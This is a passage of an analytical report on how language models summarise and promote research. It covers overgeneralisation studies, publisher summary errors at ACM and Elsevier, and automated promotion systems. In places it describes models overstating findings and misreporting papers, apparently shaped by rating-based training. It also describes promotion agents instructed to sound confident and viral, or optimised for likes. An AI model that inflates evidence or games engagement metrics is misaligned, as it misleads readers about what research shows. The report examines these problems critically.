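The 73% figure became less precise as it spread. Peters's university, Utrecht, said in its press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. But Peters and Chin-Yee had measured how broad the wording was, not whether the conclusions were wrong. The news site PsyPost wrote that summaries from newer models were "up to 73% more likely" to overgeneralise. This turned a share of cases into an increase in likelihood, and a 73% increase is much too low for LLaMA 3.3, whose summaries were generalised more than four times as often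 as the abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that six of the ten models overgeneralised, and that GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The two groups are not sharply separated, however. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 generalised summaries and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40, both about twice the number in the abstracts, but only ChatGPT-4.5 was counted among the six. Neither model met the stricter threshold that Peters and Chin-Yee had set for this analysis.

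The comparison with human experts used the full articles. The Journal Watch digests were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions, while the odds of such conclusions were 4.85 times as high in the machine-written summaries as in the digests. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely to oversimplify", but odds compare the number of texts with a feature to the number without it. If 20 of 100 expert digests were generalised, the odds would be 20 to 80. Odds 4.85 times as high would mean about 55 of 100 machine-written summaries, which is less than three times as many.

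The fivefold figure is also an average across models with very different results. Compared with the experts, the odds were about twice as high for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times as high for DeepSeek. The researchers did not compare the experts with any of the Claude models, which stayed closest to the abstracts.

### Prompts, temperature and model age

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised summary. The effect was largest for DeepSeek, whose generalised summaries rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. They tried only one wording, so their result doesn't show that careful instructions backfire in general. They recommend that developers make models report results in the past tense.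 That would reduce the number of summaries their test counts as generalised almost by definition, even if the summaries were no more accurate in other ways.

The odds of a generalised summary also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. The odds were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the most predictable setting, than at 0.7. People who use a chatbot through its website often can't change this setting, although programmers can.

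Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models did worse. This is mostly true of the medical abstracts within each company's range, since LLaMA rose from 51 to 89 and Claude from 19 to 31 and then 40. But ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the much older GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also used most of the newer models through their websites, where the temperature is unknown, while the table gives the older models' results at a temperature of 0.7. The evidence supports a warning that newer models are not automatically more careful, but it does not establish that models generally get worse.

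One possible cause is training on human ratings. If raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, models may learn to give them. Peters and Chin-Yee see some support for this in the better result of ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a preview. But one model is very little evidence, and a preview may have had just as much of this training as a full release.

### Is a broader claim always an error?

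Matt Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepts that the models broadened the wording of the abstracts but doubts that this is always a fault. Peters and Chin-Yee counted any wording broader than the original, without judging whether the study justified it. Grawitch argues that readers want summaries to help them make sense of findings, which requires some generalisation, and that scientists generalise much more freely in the discussion sections of their papers. On this view, Peters and Chin-Yee compared two kinds of writing with different purposes and counted the difference as error.

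Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of this objection. They accept that generic and present-tense claims can be justified and useful, but argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the paper's claims, not broader ones. Peters also told Live Science that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until it changes the meaning of the research.

Their own examples give both sides some support. They published nine randomly chosen pairs of sentences, and in most of them the change does little harm. In one, DeepSeek changed a statement that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer in adults with obesity to say that it "is associated" with less cancer. Few readers would draw a different conclusion from the second version.

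At least two of the nine are more serious. One abstract reported that each extra healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which presents a correlation as causal. Another abstract concluded that surgeons could carry out a procedure on blocked leg vessels safely and successfully. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", but completing an operation successfully doesn't mean the patient benefits from it.

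The bariatric surgery sentence and the diabetes sentence each counted as one generalised conclusion. Grawitch is therefore right that the published rates don't measure how often the models misled anyone. Nine pairs are far too few to estimate the share of serious changes. Errors could also be more common than the published rates, because the method doesn't count invented numbers, omissions, or further exaggeration of an abstract that was already broad.

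Grawitch's claim that abstracts are the most cautious part of a paper is weaker. It fits the medical abstracts, of which only 20 in 100 were generalised. But 108 of all 200 abstracts were generalised, so 88 of the 100 from journals outside medicine must have been. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. That test used one model and one publisher's journals, but its result counts against Grawitch's claim. If discussions are more cautious than abstracts, a summary that claims more than the abstract is even further from the researchers' considered view.

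According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Assertive words such as "prove" and "show" barely changed. This is consistent with language models removing cautious words when they edit, though other changes in the field could also have contributed. If abstracts become bolder, a machine-written summary can match its abstract more closely without describing the evidence any more accurately.

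The expert writers at Journal Watch produced useful summaries without significantly broadening the articles' claims, which is another difficulty for Grawitch's view that some broadening is part of what a summary should do. But they were writing for clinicians, and someone writing for the public might reasonably make different choices. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that lay readers, scientists and language models interpret generic claims differently, so a sentence that is harmless for one audience may mislead another.

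### The trial by the press office of Science

In a year-long trial published in September 2025, press writers at *Science* had ChatGPT summarize about 64 papers. They used three prompts, which asked for a summary in lay language, a more precise one for a high school reader, and one that followed the team's template for press briefs. The writers rated how compelling each summary was and whether it could run alongside their own work. The average scores were all between two and three out of five, according to Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*.

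Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the trial, concluded that ChatGPT could "transcribe" a study but not "translate" it, meaning that it restated the findings without explaining how they fitted into earlier research. When the team asked for one summary of two related papers, ChatGPT covered only one. It also kept calling studies "groundbreaking", a word the team avoids because nearly all research builds on earlier work, and the writers eventually added an instruction not to use it. One summary was so far off that a writer asked Eisenstadt whether she had entered the right paper.

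The writers knew which summaries were ChatGPT's, and they had a reason to judge it harshly because many people expected such programs to replace them. Eisenstadt acknowledged that they were biased. She told The Last Word on Nothing that a blinded comparison would have added to a heavy workload, and that she wanted judges who knew the studies well enough to notice if a summary left out the sample size or didn't mention that the study was done in mice. The team could have blinded the comparison and still used such judges by giving writers who had read a paper two unlabelled summaries of it, one human and one machine-written. It has since considered asking reporters to compare the two side by side.

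The writers also chose many of the papers for their difficulty, such as heavy jargon or a controversial subject. One of the ratings measured how well a summary matched the team's house style, which an accurate summary could fail to do. The averages are therefore poor evidence about accuracy. Specific errors, such as the headline claiming that childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, are better evidence because anyone can check them.

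Errors like that determine whether the tool saves any work. Eisenstadt said the summaries were too good to dismiss, but needed so much editing that she "would not bother". An editor who has to read the whole paper to find the mistakes saves only the time needed to write about 300 words. The tool could be more useful to a press office with less skilled writers, but only if someone still checks the summaries.

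### The Cochrane trial

A blinded trial the following year favoured the machine-written summaries. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, requires authors to write a plain-language summary of each review. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had ChatGPT-4o write new summaries of the 18 most recent reviews of treatments, working from their abstracts. Thirteen assessors then rated the 18 human and 18 machine-written summaries without knowing which was which. The blinding seems to have worked, because they correctly identified ChatGPT's summaries only 20% of the time.

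The researchers designed this as a non-inferiority trial, in which they decide beforehand how much worse the new option can acceptably be, then check whether the data rule out a bigger shortfall. If an ordinary trial finds no difference between two options, they may be equally good or the trial may have been too small to tell. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues set the limit at one point on a ten-point scale. If human summaries scored 8, for example, they would accept machine-written ones as long as they could rule out a true score below 7.

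ChatGPT's summaries had median scores of 9 for information, 9 for level of detail and 10 for readability, while the human authors' summaries scored 8 on all three. Assessors would have submitted ChatGPT's summary with the review in 64% of cases and the human one in 36%. When they found fault with ChatGPT's level of detail, they mostly thought the text was too superficial.

These scores measure how good the summaries seemed to readers, not whether they were accurate. Eleven of the assessors were laypeople, who could hardly have spotted a misreported result. The other two belonged to a Cochrane editorial group and also applied a ten-item checklist based on Cochrane's guidance. The checklist covers headings, jargon and whether the summary describes the results sufficiently, but has no item for factual accuracy. These two were also co-authors of the study and supplied half of the 144 sets of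 ratings.

One checklist item bears on overstatement: whether a summary describes the limitations of the evidence well enough. The two assessors judged that ChatGPT had done this in 64% of cases and the human authors in 36%. This is evidence that a language model can be more careful than the people who usually write these summaries. Both scores are still low, and a reader of the machine-written summaries would not get an adequate account of the limitations more than a third of the time.

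With early prompts, ChatGPT invented, omitted or changed content, so the researchers revised the instructions until these problems stopped in their tests. They don't know whether the human authors had followed the same guidance. The trial therefore compared a carefully instructed model with the summaries Cochrane had published. That is the right comparison for an editor choosing between the two today, but it doesn't show how well people would do with equally good instructions.

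### Why the results differ

In Peters and Chin-Yee's plain-request test, ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims of more medical abstracts than any other model except LLaMA 3.3, yet it beat human authors in the Cochrane trial. These results are compatible because a summary can be clear, well organised and popular with readers even when it overstates a finding, for example by changing "was associated with" to "lowers".

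The accuracy of a machine-written summary depends a lot on the source text. A Cochrane abstract summarises a review that has already drawn an overall conclusion from many studies, so the model mainly has to put that conclusion into simpler words. Summarising a single trial requires more care, because the result may apply only to certain patients, doses and periods. Eisenstadt similarly noticed that ChatGPT did well on review articles and badly on some research papers.

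The studies also used very different prompts. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues refined theirs until the output looked right, whereas the *Science* team kept its prompts almost unchanged for a year, and Peters and Chin-Yee used short requests like those an ordinary user might type. A publisher can develop a long prompt, but somebody pasting a preprint into a chatbot probably won't. The Cochrane trial is therefore a better guide to a publisher's official summaries, while Peters and Chin-Yee's test is a better guide to the summaries readers make for themselves.

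The human texts varied as much as the prompts. Journal Watch's expert digests and *Science*'s press briefs are a demanding standard. Cochrane's plain-language summaries are an easier one, since earlier studies had found them hard to read and uneven in quality. None of these trials used ordinary university press releases, which often exaggerate. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that press and marketing staff may overgeneralise more often than the Journal Watch experts, so the fivefold gap they found is weak evidence of how a model compares with a typical press office.

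Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of research on simplified health information, reports that accuracy was generally high. Several of the studies it covers used software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and rated GPT-4's versions "near identical" to the originals. Such software is good at detecting a change of subject, but it would probably score "exercise lowers the risk of diabetes" as very similar to "exercise is associated with a lower risk of diabetes." A summary that made this change could therefore pass the similarity test but fail the one Peters and Chin-Yee used.

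### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on 2026 models. The newest models in their study date from early 2025. The *Science* trial ran mostly in 2024 and used no models trained to reason through a problem, and the Cochrane summaries date from December 2024. The error rates in all three studies may therefore not apply to current systems.

Grawitch tried a very small version of the test, asking ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper with that paper's three prompts. The overgeneralisations did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls the result anecdotal, and it covers only one paper, which is itself about overgeneralisation.

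Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues (2026) ran the closest formal study, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*. In November 2025 they had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 summarise the two parts of an expert consensus on treating knee injuries. Three experienced physiotherapists wrote their own summaries with the same instructions, and three others rated all the texts without knowing who had written them. The ratings were generally high and showed no significant differences.

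This is encouraging, but with only two documents, the researchers could easily have missed even a large difference. They had not set a non-inferiority limit, so the result doesn't establish that the models were as good as the experts. The source also consisted mostly of recommendations that experts had already agreed on, so the models had little chance to make the mistake of turning findings into advice.

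Studies of related tasks suggest that some newer models still overstate findings. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 "frequently inflated evidence strength". When asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy, the model answered yes instead of "no evidence", even though its response noted that no randomised trials existed. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers used GPT and Gemini models to draft updates to cancer treatment guidelines. They counted 62 errors in GPT's drafts and 36 in Gemini's, and both models tended to describe modest effects as "practice-changing". These tasks require a model to combine or judge evidence, which is harder than summarising one paper.

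Factual accuracy may be improving. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* compared ChatGPT's answers to the same 61 questions in 2024 and 2026. The number of fully accurate answers rose from 53 to 57, and no answer that had been fully accurate got worse, but a change of four answers could be due to chance. The questions were also about a disease, and a model might answer medical questions more accurately without describing the limits of a particular study any more carefully.

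### A test that would settle the question

A decisive test would start with recent papers from several fields, too new to be in the models' training data. Current models would summarise each paper twice, once from an ordinary user's short request and once from a publisher's carefully developed prompt. People would summarise the same papers for the same readers, with the same instructions and length limit. The researchers would also collect the papers' existing abstracts and press releases, since machine-written summaries would replace these in practice.

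Judges who knew the field, but not who had written each summary, would then compare every claim with the full paper. This would meet Grawitch's main objection, because the judges could tell which broader claims the evidence supports. They would also record missing limitations and note whether each error could change what a reader believes or does. They would need to count excessive caution too. For clinical notes, *Possible or Definite?* (2026) sets out one measure for cases where a model removes uncertainty and another for cases where it adds uncertainty that the source did not contain.

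The test would have to be much larger than the Cochrane trial. Suppose that 10% of both human and machine-written summaries contain a serious error, and researchers want to rule out an error rate more than five percentage points higher for the machine-written ones. By the usual statistical standards, they would need roughly 560 summaries of each kind to have an 80% chance of succeeding. Eighteen of each may be enough to compare average readability scores, but not to usefully estimate how often uncommon, serious mistakes occur.

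Checking more than a thousand summaries by hand would be slow, and new models might replace the tested ones before the results came out. Software could do part of the work. *ReLay* (2026) used one language model to split summaries into single claims and another to check whether the source abstract supported them. On a small sample of 77 claims, the second model's verdicts matched the majority of three medical annotators 90.9% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. However, a checker that reads only the abstract would miss any exaggeration in the abstract itself. If a version that read full papers matched human judges as well, researchers could rerun the test on each new model without repeating the human check.

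## Machine summaries in publishers' libraries: the ACM and Elsevier cases

Publishers have added machine-written summaries to the web pages of research papers without waiting for a test like this. Authors found mistakes in the summaries of their own work at two of these publishers, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and Elsevier.

### ACM's Digital Library

On 1 January 2026 ACM made every article in its Digital Library free to read, and divided the site's other features between a free Basic edition and a paid Premium one. Premium included machine-written summaries, which had first appeared in mid-December, when ACM opened the new version early to see how people would react.

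Papers get a summary of up to 100 words in the search results and another of up to 400 words on their own page, according to the University of Latvia Library's *ACM Digital Library AI Summary and AI Podcasts*. The longer one can be twice the length of a typical abstract. ACM also offers machine-written podcasts in interview form, each combining all the papers from one conference session.

The Latvian guide says the summaries cover almost all the journals and conference proceedings that ACM published in the past five years. Heckel (2026), in *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers*, gave a bigger number, announcing that SciSummary, the company that supplies the summaries, "is processing" more than 300,000 ACM papers. That wording leaves open how many summaries had reached the site. Heckel also called the summaries accurate, but the post is an advertisement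 and offers no evidence for this.

Jack Davidson, who chairs the library's board, and Wayne Graves, its director, explained in Communications of the ACM (2026) that ACM introduced the summaries because they were less technical than abstracts and should help readers find papers, decide whether they were relevant and read more of them in full. Heckel instead saw the benefit as letting people judge a paper "without having to read the full text every time". If Heckel is right about how people use the summaries, mistakes in them do more harm, because readers who skip the full paper are less likely to notice them.

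At first, the page for each paper showed the machine-written summary by default, and readers had to select a tab to see the authors' abstract. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder wrote a social media post about this that attracted a lot of attention. Nelson, who sits on the library's board, wrote in May 2026 that nobody had told the board this would happen. He called it "a terrible idea" and guessed it might have been an oversight by someone at ACM or Atypon, which provides the site's software. ACM restored the abstract as the default soon after authors complained. Davidson and Graves mention complaints that the summaries duplicated the abstracts, but they do not mention that the summaries had replaced them as the default.

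The default matters because readers expect the text at the top of a paper's page to come from its authors, so some may well have thought the authors wrote the summary.

Authors who checked the summaries reported errors. One, posting as wilbowma, looked at several and said all of them contained subtle inaccuracies that could "very easily" mislead even experts. On the forum Hacker News, DonaldPShimoda wrote that colleagues had found at least one false or seriously misleading statement in the summary of almost every paper they checked. Neither post shows a summary alongside its paper, so readers can't tell from the posts how serious the errors were.

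DonaldPShimoda also argued that models already make mistakes about university course material, which many sources cover, so they should do worse on research papers, which have to contain something new. This argument applies better to a chatbot answering from memory than to a model summarising a paper, because the summarising model is given the paper's text. But it may still explain some errors, if a model replaces an unusual claim with a more familiar one.

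Some authors could not easily check ACM's summaries of their own papers, because the summaries were part of Premium and authors without access would have needed a subscription. Davidson and Graves say that more than 3,100 institutions received Premium through their publishing agreements with ACM, and that the vast majority of people who previously had the library's enhanced features kept them. Authors without access were therefore probably concentrated at institutions that rarely publish with ACM. Rand (2026), who had petitioned ACM to make its articles free, welcomed the change in January but complained that the new paywall covered author profiles, search and other features that used to be free.

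ACM now labels the summaries as machine-written and shows the date the model generated each one. It has also added disclaimers and a feedback button, changed how it produces the summaries, and set up a task force to write principles for its use of AI. Davidson and Graves describe the AI features as experiments.

### Elsevier's question-and-answer trial

An earlier case at Elsevier, the world's largest academic publisher, shows how an error in machine-written text affected one paper. In March 2025 the doctoral student Madison Williams-Hoffman found a machine-written set of questions and answers directly below the abstract of her first paper as lead author, according to Times Higher Education's *AI summary 'trashed author's work' and took weeks to be corrected* (2025). The paper was about radioactive material that British atomic bomb tests had left in the seabed around the Montebello Islands,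 off Western Australia.

According to the questions and answers, the study rested on three measurements, but it had used 51. The researchers collected 11 samples of sediment, divided ten of them into 50 smaller batches, and analysed the 11th, from a bay well south of the test sites, as a control. The model had apparently mixed up their method with that of an earlier study they cited.

A reader could not have caught this error by checking the abstract just above, because Williams-Hoffman, Masqué and their colleagues (2024) don't give the number of samples there. The abstract mentions "three" only as the number of bomb tests, which might make three measurements sound plausible.

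| | Authors' abstract | Machine-written answer | The study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | No number given | 3 | 51 |
| Main comparison | More radioactivity near the larger, land-based test than near the ship-based one | With 3 measurements, at least one site would have no more than a single reading | Enough readings to compare the sites |
| Effect of distance | More radioactivity closer to the explosion | Far too few readings to show a pattern | Enough readings to look for one |

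The false number contradicts none of the findings in the abstract, but it gives readers reason to doubt them. Williams-Hoffman said that if a paper in her field had analysed only three samples, "I would toss it". The error made a sound study look worthless, whereas the overstatements that Peters and Chin-Yee counted make research look stronger than it is. It also appeared while the paper was new and most likely to be read and cited.

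Elsevier had not told Williams-Hoffman about the questions and answers, so she didn't know how long the mistake had been online. Correcting it took several weeks and many messages. Elsevier later deleted the whole section, again without telling her. A colleague of hers who studies bushfires found similar mistakes in a machine-written summary of one of his papers, but the journal's editorial department never replied to him.

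Times Higher Education asked Elsevier why nobody had checked the text and why the author hadn't been told about it. A spokeswoman replied that the company regularly tested AI "with human oversight" and that this had been a short trial. She said the section was clearly labelled, linked to its sources and let users rate the answers, which encouraged them "to verify the AI content themselves". She didn't explain why Elsevier hadn't told the author. To find the mistake, readers would have had to go through the methods section and count the samples.

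Machine-written text can also misrepresent a field without summarising any one paper. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, wanted to know what her colleagues meant by "domain-general" cognition and found a definition on ScienceDirect, Elsevier's site for journals and books. She checked whether the paper linked to the definition used the term in an unusual way, according to her account in LLRX's *AI slop and the destruction of knowledge* (2025). It didn't, and she calls the definition "a complete fraud". She then wrote to Elsevier's helpdesk about such definitions and the links to them inside articles. Authors cannot refuse them, according to the account of the exchange in LLRX's *Day archives* (2025).

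ScienceDirect now also has tools that write answers on request, one about a single document and another drawing on millions of articles and book chapters. On its support page, *AI on ScienceDirect*, Elsevier advises users to check claims with fact-checking tools and, if possible, with experts. Errors in these answers are much harder to correct than errors in a summary on a paper's page, which an author can ask the publisher to fix. The author will probably never see the answer, and the next reader may get a different one.

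### Who gets to correct a summary

Nelson proposed to ACM's board that authors should be able to edit the summaries, much as people edit Wikipedia, and Fiesler made a similar suggestion. Nelson thinks there are good arguments both for asking authors' permission first and for letting them opt out afterwards. But neither approach solves the problem of authors who cannot be reached, which is likely to arise because ACM's oldest journal began in 1954.

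| Remedy | If an author responds | If nobody can reach the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before posting | The author corrects the summary before anyone reads it | No summary appears |
| Opt-out | The summary disappears, even if it was accurate | The summary stays up unchecked |
| Editing by authors | The author corrects mistakes that some readers may already have seen | Mistakes remain, unless other experts can edit too |
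| Label | Readers know that a model wrote the text | The same |
| Abstract shown first | Readers see the authors' own account before the summary | The same |

Approval before posting is the only one of these that stops errors from reaching readers, provided the author reads carefully. Yale's medical school already works this way. In a study of machine-written plain-language summaries by Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026), people checked the summaries and corrected numerical errors before readers saw them. The researchers caution that nobody has yet measured whether this saves time over writing the summaries by hand.

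The amount of work depends heavily on who checks the summaries. If each takes ten minutes, a publisher with 300,000 of them would need 50,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work for one person. An author who already knows the paper would need ten minutes. For new papers this is a small request, since publishers already send authors the final proofs to check and could include the summary. A podcast about a whole conference session would be more trouble, because every paper's authors would need to approve it.

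Approval would also help when no machine is involved. In November 2024 the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported in *Publishers Using AI-Written Abstracts of Your Work* (2024) that the publisher Wiley appeared to be using a language model to write abstracts without involving the authors. According to a correction to the article, Wiley replied that its own staff had written the abstract in question because they had not received one from the contributor. This had happened with a couple of books in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Either way, the author's grievance was that the publisher had put out a poor account of her work without asking her.

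Editing suits older papers better, because it lets a publisher post summaries without waiting for replies that may never come. But it works only if authors know the summary exists and can access it. Nelson wondered whether editing could be a Premium feature, but that would shut out the authors who already couldn't see the summaries. Authors might also use the edits to promote their work, since they exaggerate in abstracts too. A public record of changes would make this easier to spot.

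Labels are easy to add and can be used on every paper, including those whose authors have died. Elsevier says its questions and answers were clearly labelled, but the label didn't help readers see that the number of measurements was wrong. Showing the abstract first is more useful, though in that case the abstract was directly above the error and didn't reveal it.

If a paper's authors don't reply, the simplest policy would be to post no summary. Readers would lose little if the abstract is clear, but they would lose the help Nelson found valuable when reading outside his field. To offer that help for old papers, a publisher could pay specialists to check summaries of the ones people still read most, and post none for the rest.

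### From complaints to an error rate

The complaints show that errors exist, and Williams-Hoffman's case shows that they can be serious, but neither shows how common errors are. Suppose authors complain about 300 out of 300,000 summaries. Then 0.1% of the summaries would be faulty if every author with a faulty summary complained, but 10% would be if only one in 100 did.

Many authors would stay silent because they have retired, don't know about the summary or can't see it. Nelson points out that people rarely post about things they don't mind, and suspects that authors who know a machine wrote a summary will object to its phrasing even when they can find no real mistake. Davidson and Graves write that "many users found these summaries useful", but this is weak evidence too, since they don't say how many users or how ACM knows.

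Wilbowma doesn't say how many summaries "several" means or how they were chosen. If they were chosen at random, the report would be strong evidence that errors are common. For example, if half of ACM's summaries contained errors, five chosen at random would all contain errors only about 3% of the time, so finding errors in all five would suggest that the true share was higher.

On its information page, which wilbowma quotes, ACM promises "regular audits for hallucinations and other errors". To produce a usable error rate, an audit would need a random sample of the summaries on the site on a given day, covering old papers and every major field. One of the paper's authors and an independent specialist would each check the summary and the abstract against the full paper and count the serious errors. If no author replied, a second specialist would take the author's place, so that older papers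 stayed in the sample.

A sample of 400 summaries would be enough for a rough estimate. If 10% of them had a serious error, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 13%. If each of the two checkers spent an hour on every summary, the audit would take 800 hours of work. ACM would have to repeat it after any major change to the model or the instructions. The dates it now prints on the summaries would show which version each result applies to.

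## Whether automated promotion of papers turns into clickbait

A reader who sees a machine-written summary in a publisher's library has already chosen to look at the paper. A social media post has to attract readers first, so whoever writes it has a reason to overstate what the paper shows. Language models could make this worse, because they can write many posts and learn which ones get attention. They could also make promotion more accurate if they report more of a paper than a busy author would.

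### How an automated promoter works

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPR*, describe a system that automates the whole process of promoting a paper. They argue that the growing number of papers leads many scientists to rely on social media to find new work. They also report that papers get fewer citations without promotion, but this evidence is weak because they classed a paper as promoted if it got significant attention within a month of its release, and a good paper can do that without promotion.

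The PRAgent system turns a paper's PDF into a finished post for X (formerly Twitter) or RedNote, a Chinese platform where posts combine pictures and text. It consists of several agents, which are language models that have different instructions and pass their output to one another.

The first stage extracts the content. A model condenses the text. If the paper is too long to process at once, the model condenses each section and then combines the results. Other software finds the figures and tables and matches each one with the nearest caption.

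In the second stage, four agents draft the post. One writes a structured account of the research question, the main contributions, the method and the results. Another explains what each figure shows. A third rewrites the draft in the platform's style, and a fourth integrates the figures into the text.

The third stage adapts the draft to the platform again. A thread for X ends with a question and three to five hashtags, and a RedNote post gets emoji headings and three or four pictures.

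Some of the instructions encourage exaggeration. The drafting agent must sound confident and write "The method validates" instead of "The method seems to validate". This deliberately removes the cautious wording that other models drop by accident when they summarise. The agent for X must make the thread "both technically credible and excitingly viral". In a sample title for RedNote, researchers "boosted performance by 30% with one clever trick".

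Other instructions encourage accuracy, since the agent for X must support every key point with concrete results from the paper. If a method did improve performance by 30%, a post could follow all of these instructions and be true. But a paper with a modest or uncertain result has no such achievement to open with, and the instructions don't cover that case.

### Weighing accuracy against attention

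Chen and colleagues define the best post as the one with the highest weighted sum of three scores:

total = α₁ × fidelity + α₂ × platform fit + α₃ × engagement

Fidelity covers accuracy and completeness, platform fit covers style, tone and format, and engagement is the post's potential to attract its intended audience. Chen and colleagues note that these aims often conflict. The three weights (the α values) control how much each one counts.

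In an invented example, two posts describe a drug that slowed tumour growth in mice. The careful post says exactly that and scores 90 for fidelity, 60 for platform fit and 50 for engagement. The flashy one says the drug "stops cancer in its tracks" and scores 60, 80 and 90 on the same measures.

| Weights for fidelity / fit / engagement | Careful post | Flashy post |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% / 20% | **76** | 70 |
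| One third each | 67 | **77** |
| One sixth / one third / one half | 60 | **82** |

If platform fit and engagement have equal weights, the careful post wins only when fidelity gets more than half of the total weight.

PRAgent doesn't calculate this sum when it writes, because its agents follow written instructions. But the overall score that Chen and colleagues use to compare systems does have built-in weights. For posts with pictures, it is the plain average of 12 measures (two for fidelity, four for platform fit and six for engagement), which gives the weights in the last row of the table. Coverage of the paper's key facts counts for only a twelfth of the total, so a developer who picks the system with the best overall score is choosing mostly on appeal.

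### What the benchmark can and cannot catch

The scores come from PRBench, a set of 512 computer science papers, each paired with a post that a person wrote to promote it on X or RedNote. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a checklist of key facts for each paper, an expert corrected it, and three more experts rated the importance of each fact from one to five. Another language model judges how well a post conveys each fact. If a paper has three key facts with importance ratings of 5, 3 and 2, a post that fully conveys only the first two gets 8 out of 10, or 80%.

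Among the models in the main table that wrote posts directly from a one-sentence request, Qwen-2.5-VL-32B had the best overall average and scored 59.87 out of 100 on key facts. GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher on facts (61.80) but much lower overall. Fact scores rose for all 23 models the researchers compared when they ran them inside PRAgent, reaching 72.49 for Qwen-2.5-VL-32B and 83.61 for GPT-5-mini.

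Human authors scored 47.10 on the checklist across the 512 papers. GPT-5 scored 47.84 on the same papers with the one-sentence request and 72.07 inside PRAgent. Someone who describes one finding carefully and ignores the rest will miss most of the checklist, so the lower score doesn't mean that the human authors were less accurate.

The checklist mainly catches omissions and can miss exaggeration. The judge can mark down a listed fact that the post gets wrong, but no item covers claims that are in the post but not in the paper. In the example with three facts, the post could add that the method "will transform medicine" and still score 80%.

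The other fidelity measure, for authorship and title, does penalise a misleading or clickbait title. But a post that uses the paper's exact title gets only three out of five for the title, while an accurate but more engaging version can get five.

One result counts against a simple trade-off between accuracy and appeal. When the researchers removed the stage that tailors a post to its platform, fidelity fell from 70.76 to 62.94 and engagement barely changed, so tailoring seemed to make posts more faithful. Part of the effect may come from the platform instructions, which tell the model to include the authors and paper details, because posts earn fidelity points for naming the authors.

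In a comparison on 128 of the papers, people preferred the post by PRAgent with GPT-5 in 64.8% of cases and the human-written one in 11.7%, and called the rest a tie. But Chen and colleagues had asked them about overall quality, engagement and clarity, not accuracy.

### Ten papers on RedNote

Chen and colleagues also tested PRAgent on real users. They opened two new anonymous RedNote accounts with similar names and pictures. At noon each day for ten days, both accounts posted about the same recent paper. GPT-5 wrote all the posts, inside PRAgent for one account and from the one-sentence request for the other. The PRAgent account got 604% more watch time, 438% more likes and 575% more profile visits.

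Both accounts posted machine-written text, so the test doesn't show whether PRAgent does better than a human author. The control account always used a screenshot of the paper's first page, whereas PRAgent chose figures from the paper. On a platform built around images, this difference could explain much of the gap.

Each method had only one account, so luck also matters. If RedNote's recommendation software favoured an account after an early success, that account's later posts would benefit too. The margin was largest for the tenth paper, which fits this explanation, though that paper may have been more appealing.

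The researchers measured likes, saves, shares and similar reactions, but not whether the posts were accurate or what readers learned from them. Readers also couldn't click through to the paper, because RedNote blocks posts with external links, according to *A Vision for Auto Research with LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

These ten papers appear to be almost all the field data on machine-written posts about research. Kong and colleagues, whose survey runs to June 2026, still list research dissemination as an underexplored area.

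### Models that learn from likes

PRAgent's instructions stay the same however its posts perform, but Liu and colleagues propose a system called Promotion-Zero that would adapt. One agent would collect each post's views, likes, comments, shares and saves. A second would compare them with past results at intervals from one hour to seven days, and a third would then adjust the strategy for each platform. None of the measures they list concerns accuracy. If exaggerated posts got more likes, the system would learn to exaggerate without being told to.

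*Modeling Public Perceptions of Science in Media* (2025), an analysis of 95,465 Reddit posts about science, gives some idea of what an automated promotion system would learn. When users posted the same story in different words, the versions that software rated as more important, surprising or fun got higher scores. Posts that required specialist knowledge did worse. A surprising post can be accurate, so this doesn't show that readers reward false claims, but exaggeration also makes a post seem more important and surprising.

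In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on this kind of feedback in a simulation. The models wrote posts about news articles, with instructions to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts". For each training article, a model wrote two posts. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 social media users with different personalities and chose which post each would like.

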